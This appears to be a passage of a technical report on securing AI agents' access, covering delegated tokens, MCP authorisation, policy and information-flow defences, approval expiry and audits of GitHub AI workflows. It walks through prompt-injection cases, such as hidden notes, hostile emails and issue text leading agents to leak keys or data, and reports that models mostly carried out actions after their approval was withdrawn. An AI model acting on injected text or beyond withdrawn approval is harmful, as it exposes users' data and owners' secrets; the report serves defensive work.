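| Event | Shared service account | A's own token | Policy check on a shared account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A asks for B's order | Only the model can refuse | The order service refuses | The check refuses |
| A hidden note asks the agent to change A's address | Only the model can refuse | Only the model can refuse | The check refuses unless A confirms |
| A asks for a refund above the price paid | Only the model can refuse | Depends on the refund tool | The check refuses |
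| A reaches B's order through a search tool that skips the check | Only the model can refuse | The order service refuses | Only the model can refuse |

The shop should use both the token and the policy check, so that the order service still protects B if someone adds a tool and forgets to connect it to the check.

### Delegated tokens and the Model Context Protocol

MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a procedure for obtaining tokens like A's. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth, the standard that lets people give one website limited access to their account on another. The *client* is the program that connects the agent to an MCP server:

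1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, and its reply identifies where to get a token and which *scopes*, or kinds of access, the request needs.
2. The client opens a browser page where the user can approve the access.
3. An *authorisation server* issues a token for that particular MCP server.
4. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server must check that the token was meant for it.
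5. If a later request needs more access, the server refuses it and names the missing scopes. The client can then ask the user to approve a new token.

A server must not accept tokens meant for other services or pass them on. Otherwise, a carelessly built weather tool that received someone's email token could use it to read their mail. The last step lets a client start with little access and request more when it needs it.

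A scope such as `files:read` describes a kind of access, not whose files the client may read. In the shop, a token with a scope for reading orders protects B only if the order service also selects orders by the customer named in the token. Authorisation is also optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate directly with the client should take their credentials from that machine instead of following this procedure.

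MCP covers one client and one server, but an agent may delegate part of its work to another agent. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found that MCP doesn't require each agent in such a chain to receive less access than the one before, and doesn't record the chain. They also found no built-in limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three toolkits for building agents. They ran a test on LangGraph, inspected the code of the other two and read MCP's specification.

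Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product in this area. They built a small *broker*, a program that issues a new token each time one agent delegates to another. Each new token allows no more than the previous one, expires soon and works only for the agent that receives it. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when every agent shared the same token. The size of this gap mostly reflects how they built the simulation, but in real systems that use such a broker, a hijacked agent's reach should still depend on its task instead of the size of the company. The broker took about 2.6 microseconds per decision, which is negligible beside the time a model takes to respond.

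A stolen token still works if the attacker can also present the sub-agent's identity. A hijacked agent can misuse the access its task requires, and no token can prevent that.

### Permission sets

An owner needs a precise way to describe what each requester may do. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) represents a permission as a resource and an action. Resources form a hierarchy, so a permission can cover a whole calendar year, one month or one day. A "?" matches any value at its level. For example, `Year(2026)::Month(?)::Day(15)` with the action `read` allows an agent to read events on the 15th of every month in 2026.

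When an agent makes a call, the application works out which resources the call needs. AC4A then subtracts the resources that each granted permission covers and allows the call only if nothing remains. If an agent needs to read January to March and has permission for January and February, March remains and the call fails. AC4A repeats this for each action, so permission to read never counts as permission to write.

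The shop could give A's session read permission for `Customer(A)::Order(?)`. A request for B's order needs `Customer(B)::Order(1042)`. Subtracting A's permission from this requirement removes nothing, so AC4A refuses the call. If someone grants `Customer(?)::Order(?)` instead, the check passes for every customer's orders, much as a wildcard in a trigger gate admits every sender.

Sharma and Grossman point out that AC4A can enforce only the permissions it receives, and that it relies on each application to match calls to resources correctly. It also can't stop an agent from inferring something from data it is allowed to read. For example, an agent that can see a meeting marked "weekly" in this week's calendar can infer that there will be one next week. They demonstrated the system on a game and a flight-booking task, but didn't measure how well it resists attacks. For the shop, AC4A's main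 advantage is that its decision on A's request doesn't depend on how A words it.

### Policies written from the user's request

Fixed permissions are often broader than a particular task needs. A may cancel any of their own orders, but an agent that A has asked to summarise a delivery note shouldn't cancel one. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write a narrower policy for each task:

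1. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model reads the user's request and lists the permitted tools, with conditions on their arguments.
2. Code compares every tool call with the list and blocks any call that matches no rule.
3. After each tool result, the model can propose a new policy.
4. A *solver*, a program that answers logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one didn't.
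5. If it wouldn't, the program adopts the new policy automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the program adopts a new policy *P*′ without approval only if

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the model that writes the policy proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack. This change needs approval. Later, one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction misleads the model, the solver detects that adding a tool for sending email would widen the policy, and the approver can refuse.

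On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Progent had little effect on ordinary tasks in either test. Both tests used GPT-4o, an old model, with every policy expansion approved automatically. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, so reviewing them would take much less effort than approving every call.

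This protects a user from hostile text, but it doesn't protect the shop from the user. If A asks for order 1042, a policy written from A's request will probably allow the agent to look it up, even if it belongs to someone else. The shop therefore also needs a fixed rule that limits A to A's own orders. Progent supports such rules. It checks them first, and a task's policy can't override them.

### Tracking where data came from

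Two other designs, CaMeL and FIDES, track the origin of each piece of data so that code can check it before a tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL uses two models. The first reads the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent will use and when, without ever seeing the data those tools return. The second reads that data, for example to summarise it, but has no tools. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may receive it, and applies a policy before each call.

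If A asks for a summary of the delivery notes on A's orders, the program might fetch the notes, summarise them and show A the result. A hostile note could distort the summary, but it couldn't add a refund, because the program contains no refund step. *SPA* (2026) points out that CaMeL's protection for the data itself depends on someone writing a correct policy for each tool.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, which Microsoft developed. It gives each value two labels, one for whether the value is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines two values, only people who may read both may read the result:

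readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

In the shop, A and the staff may read A's order, and B and the staff may read B's. If the agent puts both orders in one summary, only the staff may read it, so a policy can stop the agent from sending it to A. Unlike a policy written from A's request, this protects B from A's requests, as long as the shop labels the orders correctly.

Once the main model reads untrusted text, FIDES treats everything the model does next as untrusted, and policies may block tools with serious effects. To keep the agent useful, FIDES stores fetched untrusted text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If the agent needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, a separate model without tools can read the email and return only yes or no.

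The drawback is that the agent completes fewer ordinary tasks. The table combines results from different tests, so it shows each method's effect but doesn't rank the methods. A dash means the paper gives no single figure.

| Method and test | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it | Ordinary tasks completed without it | Ordinary tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
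| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same | About the same |
| FIDES, AgentDojo office tasks | 33 | 0 | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| FIDES, AgentDojo banking tasks | 48 | 0 | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL on each agent, MultiAgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.2% | – | – |
| CaMeL across all agents, MultiAgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.0% | – | – |
| APPA, AgentThreatBench | 30.0–39.5% | 0 of 720 | 90.0–92.5% | 64.2–76.7% |

Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES is designed to block, so some of its failures are deliberate. Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o for these figures, and the stronger o1 did better. APPA is a newer system that tracks information in a similar way and tries to let the agent continue after a blocked call. *APPA* (2026) leaves out AgentDojo because leading models now resist its attacks without any defence. The large reductions on AgentDojo may therefore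 mean little for current models. Some attacks did succeed against FIDES in the tests with APPA, but the FIDES policies used there didn't cover requirements such as sending data only to an exact recipient.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail when agents work together, even if each agent uses it. They asked one agent to send a summary of job applications to a colleague. That agent passed the summary to a second agent as part of an ordinary request. The second agent trusted everything in the request, so a hostile instruction in the applications made it email the data to an outsider. The fix is to send instructions and data through separate channels. This reduces the number of tasks completed, but the reduction is smaller with stronger models.

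*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that giving sensitive tools to specific agents can help reduce the loss. For example, the shop could give the refund tool to an agent that never reads delivery notes.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a simpler test that an owner can apply without any of these systems. As Microsoft states it, an AI workflow should never do all three of the following:

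- process untrusted input
- have access to sensitive systems or secrets
- change something or communicate with the outside world

To steal a secret through prompt injection, an attacker needs a way to get instructions to the agent, an agent that can read the secret, and a way to send the secret out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft.

An agent that labels issues on a public repository reads strangers' text and changes labels, so it mustn't have access to secrets. The project's files are already public, but the agent needs a key for the model and a token for adding labels. If its tools can read either one, it breaks this rule. The owner could keep both in a separate program that forwards the agent's requests. Alternatively, the agent could have no tools and return a label, which a script checks and applies.

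Meeting the rule doesn't always make an agent safe. In the documentation case, the agent read a stranger's issue and proposed a malicious change to a public page. It needed no secrets, so an owner could reasonably have decided that a similar agent met the rule. The rule is better at preventing theft than at preventing harmful changes. It also applies to one workflow at a time, so an owner could miss a link like the cache that connected Cline's issue sorter to its releases.

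The shop's support agent has to do all three things to be useful. Using A's token reduces the risk because the agent can then reach only A's data. But a seller's hidden note might still make the agent send that data to the seller. The policy check therefore needs to limit where the agent can send information as well as what it can read.

### One tool isolated, another not

A policy check or sandbox protects a secret only if it covers every tool that could reach the secret. In June 2026, Microsoft described a case in which claude-code-action isolated one tool but not another. The action's Bash tool ran shell commands in a sandbox from which the action had removed credentials. The Read tool, which opens files, ran inside the agent's main process, which held the key for Anthropic's service. The operating system made that process's settings, including the key, available as a file. In a test workflow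 that strangers could start, Microsoft's researchers got the agent to read that file and reveal the key.

The isolation was on during this test. GitHub also tries to hide credentials in a workflow's output by looking for known patterns, but these didn't match the key in the form the model printed. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April, and on 5 May Anthropic released a fix in Claude Code 2.1.128 that stops the Read tool from opening a set of sensitive system files.

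This closes the route Microsoft found, but it resembles the repair that Hardy rejected for the Tymshare compiler, which was to list the files the compiler mustn't touch. A new tool might also need the same list. It would be safer to keep the key out of any process that runs the agent's tools, or to run every tool in the same sandbox.

The shop could make the same mistake by checking ownership in its order tool but not in its search tool. It should route all tool calls through one program that refuses calls to any tool it has no rule for, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

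### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

Checking every call separately can still miss a problem that involves several of them. Suppose the shop lets its agent issue refunds of up to £50 without asking staff. Ten £50 refunds to one customer would all pass the check, although the shop never meant to let the agent pay a customer £500.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a similar problem with calendar information. An agent could share details one at a time, but the user had agreed to only a limited total. Without a guard, the agent exceeded that total in 22 of 60 runs with Qwen3-30B and in none with Gemma-4. For Qwen3-30B, a guard that compared each action with the user's purpose only reduced the violations to 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total stopped every violation and didn't block any harmless run in the test. The shop could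 therefore add a daily refund limit for each customer to its policy check.

Pandey and colleagues also describe a kind of violation that a running total can't catch. A scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when someone is free, but not why they are busy. On two days with the same free slots, it offers 10 o'clock when the busy slot contains an ordinary meeting and 11 o'clock when it contains a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable by itself, but the difference between them could reveal the interview.

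They proved that a guard that examines one run at a time can't detect this without also blocking acceptable runs. Tests of nine models as guards supported this. When the models judged the actions one at a time, eight never blocked the pair in 30 attempts, and the ninth blocked it three times. When they saw both runs together, eight recognised the problem every time, and the ninth did so in 17 of 30 attempts.

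The six existing defences reviewed, including CaMeL and FIDES, all examine each run separately. This finding is based on their published designs, not on tests of the software. Real agents may rarely leak information this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't do so in 80 trials. For very sensitive information, an owner can avoid the problem by giving the assistant only a list of free slots, so that it doesn't know why the other times are busy.

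### Permissions that change when a conversation gets long

A model can handle only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation approaches the limit, many agent programs ask a model to summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary. This is called *compaction*. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei, Fei and colleagues recorded for *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026), Claude Code and Codex placed the summary in a user message.

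This causes trouble for systems such as Progent, which read the user's latest message to decide what the agent may do. The summary can include text from web pages and emails, but the policy writer treats it all as the user's words. Progent's own integrations avoid some of this by writing one policy per session. But in the study, an agent with a fixed policy completed 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% when the researchers wrote a new policy for each request.

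In one test, a user named the account they paid rent to, and an attacker planted a notice giving a different account. The notice contained no instructions. After compaction, the new policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy writer and 59% with another. A policy based on the user's own words never allowed this. Leading models usually marked hidden instructions in their summaries but rarely marked false data.

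Fei and colleagues proved that better wording can't fully solve this. Let *p*ᴳ be the probability that a system accepts a genuine record and *p*ᶠ the probability that it accepts a forged one. If the system sees only text, with nothing to identify who wrote it, then

*p*ᴳ − *p*ᶠ ≤ *d*

where *d* measures how different genuine and forged records look, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinguishable. If an attacker copies the style of a real notice perfectly, *d* is 0 and the system has to accept both equally often.

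In their repair, the agent reads the summary, while the policy writer reads only the user's original messages, which the program marks with a cryptographic tag on arrival and copies unchanged. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the program allows no tool calls. No hostile action succeeded in 40 attacked runs. But if the user asks the agent to take a payee from a document, the program still has to establish who wrote the document.

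The shop's ownership rule avoids this problem, provided it takes A's identity from the login. Summarising the conversation doesn't change who logged in.

### Approvals that expire before the action

An agent may act on an approval minutes or hours after receiving it. Suppose an employee of the shop approves a refund for A's missing parcel, then learns that the parcel has arrived and withdraws the approval. If the agent checked for approval before the withdrawal and pays afterwards, the shop loses the money.

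Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 repaired flaws in three agent products. In 12, the approval had never covered the action the agent took. In the other five, the approval still applied after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is for the service that makes the change to check the approval in the same operation, leaving no gap between the two. A single approval must be in force, match the exact action and rest on facts that are still true. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket and approval 4 covers version 8. The ticket is now at version 8, but somebody has withdrawn approval 4. A program that checks the conditions separately could allow the change because approval 3 is in force and approval 4 names the current version, although neither approval permits it.

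In one experiment, agents fixed software bugs, but someone withdrew permission to publish to the live system just before they tried to publish the fixes. A service that checked only whether the files had changed accepted all 12 attempts, while one that also checked the approval refused all 12. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published to a test system instead, for which they had separate permission and which their instructions allowed.

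Telling the agent about the withdrawal helped, but less reliably. With timely notice, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, while Qwen and Gemma did worse. Without notice, all five usually went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change. The approval check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds. The check covers only actions that pass through it, and an outage in the approval service can block legitimate work.

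People also change their minds about part of a request. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records which approvals depend on which facts. If a user changes one passenger's travel date, the system cancels the approval for that passenger's flight but keeps the other passenger's. It then asks only for what is missing. In tests on airline and shopping tasks with three models, this improved safety and the share of tasks completed. It should also make approval less tiring, because people don't have to confirm details that haven't changed.

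### Standards for agent identity and authorisation

MCP is the most established standard specifically for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits and describes the July version as strengthening authorisation. MCP's rules determine which server a token is for, but the service behind that server still has to decide which customer's records to return.

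In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) published a paper asking how organisations should identify AI agents, control what they may do and keep records of their actions. The comment period, which closed on 2 April, drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's description of the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

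NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later article based partly on these comments, argues that many companies are repeating old mistakes with agents, such as giving them people's passwords and using keys that never expire. It recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to the person or system that operates it. It also warns companies not to rely too heavily on human approval.

The article lists existing and emerging standards that could help:

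| Standard | What it could do for an agent |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Give the agent limited access on someone's behalf |
| SPIFFE | Give the agent's program an identity it can prove |
| DPoP | Make a stolen token useless without the holder's secret key |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describe a specific permission more precisely than a scope |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the requester's permissions through a chain of services |
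| AuthZEN | Let programs ask a separate policy service for a decision in a standard way |

A shop with one agent could already build most of what it needs from these parts. Chains of agents are harder. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard combination that narrows a token at every step, ties it to the next agent and enforces its limits outside the model. Agents that customers bring themselves are also difficult. If a customer gives their password to an agent, a business may not be able to tell the two apart, and NIST notes that work on a solution is at an early stage.

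NIST hasn't yet issued a finished guide. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is running the project, now titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). The centre reports that it has published a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, and is still accepting feedback. It has not yet produced a draft project description or decided whether a demonstration would be the best next step.

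## Auditing the checks

An audit of an agent's access controls has to check whether the rules would protect the owner if the software followed them exactly, and whether the software does follow them. A wildcard on an agent that holds a publishing key is a bad rule even if the software applies it correctly. The default rule in claude-code-action, which admits only people with write access, is a good one, but until January 2026 a flaw in the software let strangers' bots past it.

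### Design and operation

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard from the US regulator of company auditors, distinguishes a control's *design effectiveness* from its *operating effectiveness*. A control is designed effectively if it would prevent the problem when people operate it as prescribed. It operates effectively if it works that way in practice.

The fifth revision of SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (Pillitteri, 2022), gives the US government's procedures for assessing security controls. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) describes the aim as finding out whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A wildcard in an access rule can meet the first two criteria but fail the third by letting in people the owner meant to keep out.

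*800-53a*, a set of notes on the guide, lists its three methods as examine, interview and test. For an agent, examining means reading the configuration and the code that applies it. Interviews are necessary because configuration files don't usually record whom the owner would trust with each action. NIST defines a test as exercising something under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with what was expected. For a trigger gate, that means sending a message from an account the rule should refuse.

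Each method finds problems that the others miss. The shortcut for names ending in "[bot]" was in the action's code, so a maintainer who read only the project's workflow file couldn't have seen it. A test from one stranger's account wouldn't reveal that the list of permitted bots contains a name nobody has registered. Reading each control separately isn't enough either. The flaw that let a late comment into a maintainer's run involved two controls that, according to Jha, "looked correct in isolation".

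PCAOB ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control oneself. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. PCAOB also notes that showing that a control fails generally takes less evidence than showing that it works. For example, one stranger starting an agent that should have refused them shows that the access check has failed, but one refusal shows only how the check treats that account and that kind of message.

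### OpenClaw's audit command

OpenClaw's *Security CLI* describes a command, `openclaw security audit`, that examines an assistant's configuration. By default, the command reads the settings and the files on disk. With `--deep`, it also examines the running gateway and runs checks that plugins supply.

Many of its findings concern a single setting, such as a short password. The more useful ones combine who can write to the assistant with what the assistant can do. OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* includes these:

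| Finding | Who can write | What the agent can do | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open_channels_with_exec` | People in shared or public rooms | Run commands | Warning or critical |
| `open_groups_with_elevated` | Anyone in an open group | Use tools with elevated permissions | Critical |
| `open_groups_with_runtime_or_fs` | Anyone in an open group | Run commands or use files without a sandbox or a limit to its workspace | Warning or critical |

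This design is sensible because whether an admission rule is safe depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that can only chat triggers none of these findings, even in an open group.

The audit also adjusts the severity of some findings based on other settings. By default, agents on one gateway can read each other's conversations. If the owner runs several agents, the audit reports this as information. It raises this to a warning if the settings suggest that the agents serve people with different levels of trust, such as when one agent runs in a sandbox and another doesn't. The audit also warns about models with 300 billion parameters or fewer if they can browse the web outside a sandbox.

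These checks detect exposure from settings, so they can miss exposure that the settings don't show. For example, an owner who has approved two hundred strangers one at a time may have a configuration much like a family's. The audit does catch some weak identity checks, such as Discord, Slack or Microsoft Teams lists that rely on changeable names or email addresses.

Adding `--fix` makes the command repair some problems. It changes open groups to `allowlist` and tightens the permissions on sensitive files. It doesn't disable tools, change passwords, remove plugins or alter how the gateway connects to the network. OpenClaw's list of repairs doesn't include direct messages, so if an owner has opened those to everyone, they will probably stay open.

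Closing groups automatically follows Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe rule, but the WhatsApp repair needs review. If the owner hasn't listed permitted senders in the configuration, the repair copies the stored list of approved senders into the new group list, so people approved only for direct messages can gain access through groups. OpenClaw fixed a flaw with a similar effect in its BlueBubbles plugin.

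An owner can also *suppress* a finding, which hides it from the main results. This is useful when the owner has deliberately made an assistant public, because known warnings make new ones easy to overlook. Each suppression applies to one type of finding. The owner can narrow it to findings whose text contains particular words, and can record a reason.

A broad suppression could hide a new problem of the same type. For example, if an owner accepts the warning about one plugin and suppresses every finding of that type, the warning about a more dangerous plugin installed later may not appear either. OpenClaw reduces this risk by including a notice in the audit that suppressions are active, which the owner can't hide, and by listing the hidden findings in the audit's machine-readable output.

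The agent may also be able to change the suppressions. OpenClaw applies its ordinary rules for shell commands to such changes, and by default those rules let commands on the host machine run without approval. Someone who took over the agent could therefore hide warnings about it. An auditor should run the command with a clean suppression configuration, or at least read the suppressed findings.

### Rules that look for one character

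A *lint rule* is an automatic check that searches a file for a known mistake. The rule from sisaku-security examines GitHub workflows and reports a high-severity problem if an AI action has `allowed_non_write_users` set to exactly "*". It can run on every proposed change, and its results are easy to understand. But it misses equally broad rules:

- In codex-action, `allow-users: "*"` admits everyone, but the setting has a different name.
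- In claude-code-action, `allowed_bots: "*"` admits every bot.
- A run-gemini-cli workflow without a condition admits anyone who can cause the event, and has no access setting for the rule to read.
- A list of five hundred named accounts may include people whom nobody on the project knows, and the rule ignores named lists.

sisaku-security also advises owners to treat any workflow that starts on new issues as public, whatever the setting. That covers much more than the rule does. It is cautious for a workflow that uses the default write-access check, but correct about any steps that run before that check.

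Anthropic's repository has a broader check, the job from OctavianGuzu that comments on any change to `allowed_non_write_users`. It flags a long list of names as well as "*". An automatic review by Claude pointed out that the first version would also comment on documentation that mentioned the setting. Because the job looks for changes to the setting, it may not comment when somebody gives a more powerful tool to an agent that strangers can already start.

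A lint rule for prompts can have a similar gap. sisaku's rule searches an action's prompt for expressions that insert text from untrusted users. Trail of Bits' *Agentic Actions Auditor*, a set of instructions for auditing workflows with an AI coding agent, warns that this text can also reach the model through an environment variable, with nothing suspicious in the prompt itself, and calls this the most commonly missed route. sisaku recommends fixing flagged prompts by moving the text into an environment variable, so a workflow that follows this advice would pass sisaku's rule but still be flagged by the Trail of Bits audit.

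Trail of Bits, a security company, treats a wildcard as making a workflow's other weaknesses more serious, but rates the wildcard alone only "Info" or "Low" if the auditor finds no route for hostile text. This seems closer to the actual risk than sisaku-security's fixed "High" rating. If outsiders can start an agent but not influence it, they can still waste the owner's money but can't easily do much else.

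### Following a stranger's text through a workflow

Wang and colleagues built a program, TaintAWI, that searches for taint paths instead of particular settings. Their May 2026 study of GitHub workflows used it to read workflow files without running them. The program works in five steps:

1. It marks text that an outsider can write, such as issue titles, comments, branch names and commit messages.
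2. It follows this text through environment variables, scripts and the outputs that one job passes to another.
3. If the text enters a language model's prompt, it treats the model's whole reply as open to the outsider's influence, even if the reply repeats none of the outsider's words.
4. It records a path if the text reaches the prompt of an agent with tools, or if the model's reply reaches a script that can change something.
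5. It discards any path that a guard closes to outsiders.

Let *s* be text that an outsider can write and *k* a prompt or script that could do harm. TaintAWI reports a workflow if

*s* ⇝ *k*, and no guard stops the outsider

where ⇝ means that the text, or something the model derived from it, can flow from one to the other.

Guards include lists of permitted users, checks on the author's association with the project, and approval by a maintainer. A wildcard list doesn't count as a guard because it lets everyone in. An instruction in the prompt to ignore injection attempts doesn't count either, because the model that has to follow it also reads the hostile text.

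The main example is the workflow that sorts issues in openai/codex, the public repository for OpenAI's coding agent. In Wang and colleagues' simplified version, a new issue starts a job that runs codex-action. The job puts the issue's title and body into the prompt and asks for suitable labels. A second job takes the reply and runs a command that adds those labels to the issue.

The workflow has two taint paths. The issue's text reaches an agent, which might use its tools on the issue author's behalf, and the agent's reply reaches a script that edits the issue. codex-action checks who may start it, but the workflow set `allow-users` to "*", so TaintAWI treated both paths as open.

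The severity depends on what each path can reach. The simplified script takes the issue's number from GitHub, so a stranger who influenced the model's reply could mislabel only their own issue. An official example workflow for Google's run-gemini-cli took the number from the model's reply. It checked the labels but not whether the model had been asked to sort that issue, so one hostile issue could change the labels on another. Google corrected the example after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw, but they found more than 100 workflows that had adopted the example or something similar.

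GitHub's template for summarising new issues pasted the model's summary directly into a shell command, where a quotation mark in the summary could let the rest of the summary run as a command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of TaintAWI's reports concerned workflows that still used the old version.

### What TaintAWI found

TaintAWI analysed 13,392 workflows in about 12 minutes. It found taint paths in 881 and an effective guard in 362 of those, leaving 519 reports. Wang and colleagues reviewed the reports by hand and confirmed 496, or 95.6%. Of these, 343 were new. Other people had already reported the remaining 153, which were still unfixed.

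Of the 362 workflows with a guard, 306 relied only on a check built into the action, 27 only on one that the project had written, and 29 on both. This is good evidence for putting checks in the action itself, since few projects add their own. However, Wang and colleagues excluded flaws inside the actions, so a workflow could count as guarded even if somebody had found a way past the guard.

Wang and colleagues counted 21 actions with a caller check out of 1,033, or 2%. Leaving out the 301 actions that didn't use a language model raises the share only to about 3%. Checks are more common in practice, because two of the 21 actions, claude-code-action and codex-action, appear in roughly 43% of the workflows.

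The confirmed cases are uneven too:

| Action | Built-in check on the caller | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share of workflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai-inference | No | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| run-gemini-cli | No | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| claude-code-base-action | No | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| codex-action | Yes | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| claude-code-action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

The last column is calculated from the study's counts rather than reported there. The pattern fits the argument for built-in checks, but other differences could explain part of it. Projects use these actions for different jobs, and TaintAWI follows only text that the workflow passes to the model, so it could miss text that claude-code-action collects itself.

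Of the confirmed cases, 393 (79%) used GitHub's ai-inference action, which generates text. The harm comes from what a later script does with that text. Most of the cases are therefore more like the old mistake of a script trusting input that a stranger has influenced than like an agent choosing to misuse its tools. They are easier to fix because the script can reject any reply outside a fixed set.

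The comparison with other scanners also needs care, because Wang and colleagues compiled the 496 confirmed cases from TaintAWI's own reports. The four rivals therefore got no credit for real problems that TaintAWI had missed. They raised between 831 and 2,079 alerts each, but found only 66 to 78 of the confirmed cases. Two of them, Argus and CodeQL, received a list of the actions' prompt inputs but no rules for following a model's reply into a script. None of the four found any of the 419 cases that involved such a script. Each found between 64% and 76% of the 103 cases where text reached an agent's prompt.

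To look for cases TaintAWI had missed, Wang and colleagues checked 400 alerts that only rival scanners had raised, and 13 were real. If that rate held for all the rivals' other alerts, TaintAWI would have missed up to about 190 cases, and probably fewer, because several scanners may have flagged the same workflow. The sample also supports TaintAWI, since the other 387 alerts were false. A maintainer with an hour to review alerts would do better with TaintAWI's reports, but an empty report doesn't prove that a workflow is safe.

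Wang and colleagues disagree with Trail of Bits about one remedy. They recommend giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. Trail of Bits includes such commands among the routes an auditor should investigate. As when the text is passed through an environment variable, the model still reads what the stranger wrote.

### What counts as a vulnerability

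When an auditor reports an open path, OpenClaw closes the report if it shows only prompt injection or is based solely on the default that lets agents read each other's sessions. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, count a case once a stranger's text can reach an agent or script that could do harm.

OpenClaw's position makes sense for a software maker deciding what to repair. No update can make a model immune to injection, and a setting that opens a group to everyone is working as described when strangers can use the group. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, such reports could draw attention away from flaws that an update can fix, such as the one that let a stranger inherit a recycled Telegram username.

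The researchers' position makes more sense for the owner. A stranger who reaches a publishing key does the same damage whether a programming error or a poor setting let them in. Counting paths also doesn't depend on one model's behaviour, which may change when the owner switches to a cheaper model. Owners can close many of these paths, for example by removing a tool or adding a guard.

Wang and colleagues had received 26 responses from maintainers, 24 of whom had accepted the report or fixed the problem. OpenAI and Google acknowledged the other two reports, and Google also corrected its example. People who disagree may be less likely to reply, so this doesn't show what most maintainers think. But two of the fixed workflows, in the medical imaging program nnU-Net and the model-training toolkit XTuner, received entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities.

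The dispute is partly about who has to act. OpenClaw's audit marks an open group with elevated tools as critical because it creates "high-impact prompt-injection paths", but OpenClaw expects the owner to fix the problem. That is fair when the owner chose the dangerous setting. It is less convincing when the danger comes from a default or an official example, because owners may never have chosen it, and only the vendor can correct the version that everyone copies.

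An audit report is more useful if it states what a stranger could cause through each path, rather than how the path is classified. A path that leads to a wrong label and one that leads to a stolen publishing key each count as one case in a total like 496, but a maintainer should fix the path to the publishing key first.

### An audit of one configuration

Suppose an open-source project has an agent that prepares fixes for bugs that strangers report. All the details here are invented.

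| Part of the set-up | Configuration |
|---|---|
| Repository | Public; six maintainers have write access |
| Trigger | A comment containing "/helper" |
| Who may start the agent | The six maintainers, two named volunteers and a bot listed as `translate-sync` |
| Text the model receives | The issue and all its comments |
| Tools | Read and edit files, run the tests, post comments, upload changes to a separate branch |
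| Credentials on the runner | A repository token, a key for the model and a package publishing key |

The auditor begins by asking the maintainers whom they trust to do what. They trust all eight people and the bot to have the agent propose changes, because a maintainer reviews each proposal. They trust only two maintainers to publish a release.

Anyone with a GitHub account can comment on an issue because the repository is public. An app that the project has never installed can also comment. The phrase "/helper" doesn't narrow this group, because anyone can see it in earlier comments.

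The rule's list admits nine principals. It works for proposing changes, because the maintainers trust all nine to do that, but not for publishing, which seven of them shouldn't be able to do. This matters only if the agent can reach the publishing key, so the auditor makes a note to check whether it can.

The action checks through GitHub whether a maintainer's account has write access, which stays accurate when somebody leaves, but it identifies the bot by comparing names. The auditor finds that the project's translation app is called `translation-sync`, while the name in the entry is `translate-sync`. Nobody has registered that name, so a stranger could register it and start the agent. The maintainers never noticed the mistake because the real bot has never needed the agent, and they delete the entry.

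The list has the volunteers' usernames, so the auditor contacts both through another channel. One still uses their account, but the other left the project in May, and the maintainers remove that name too.

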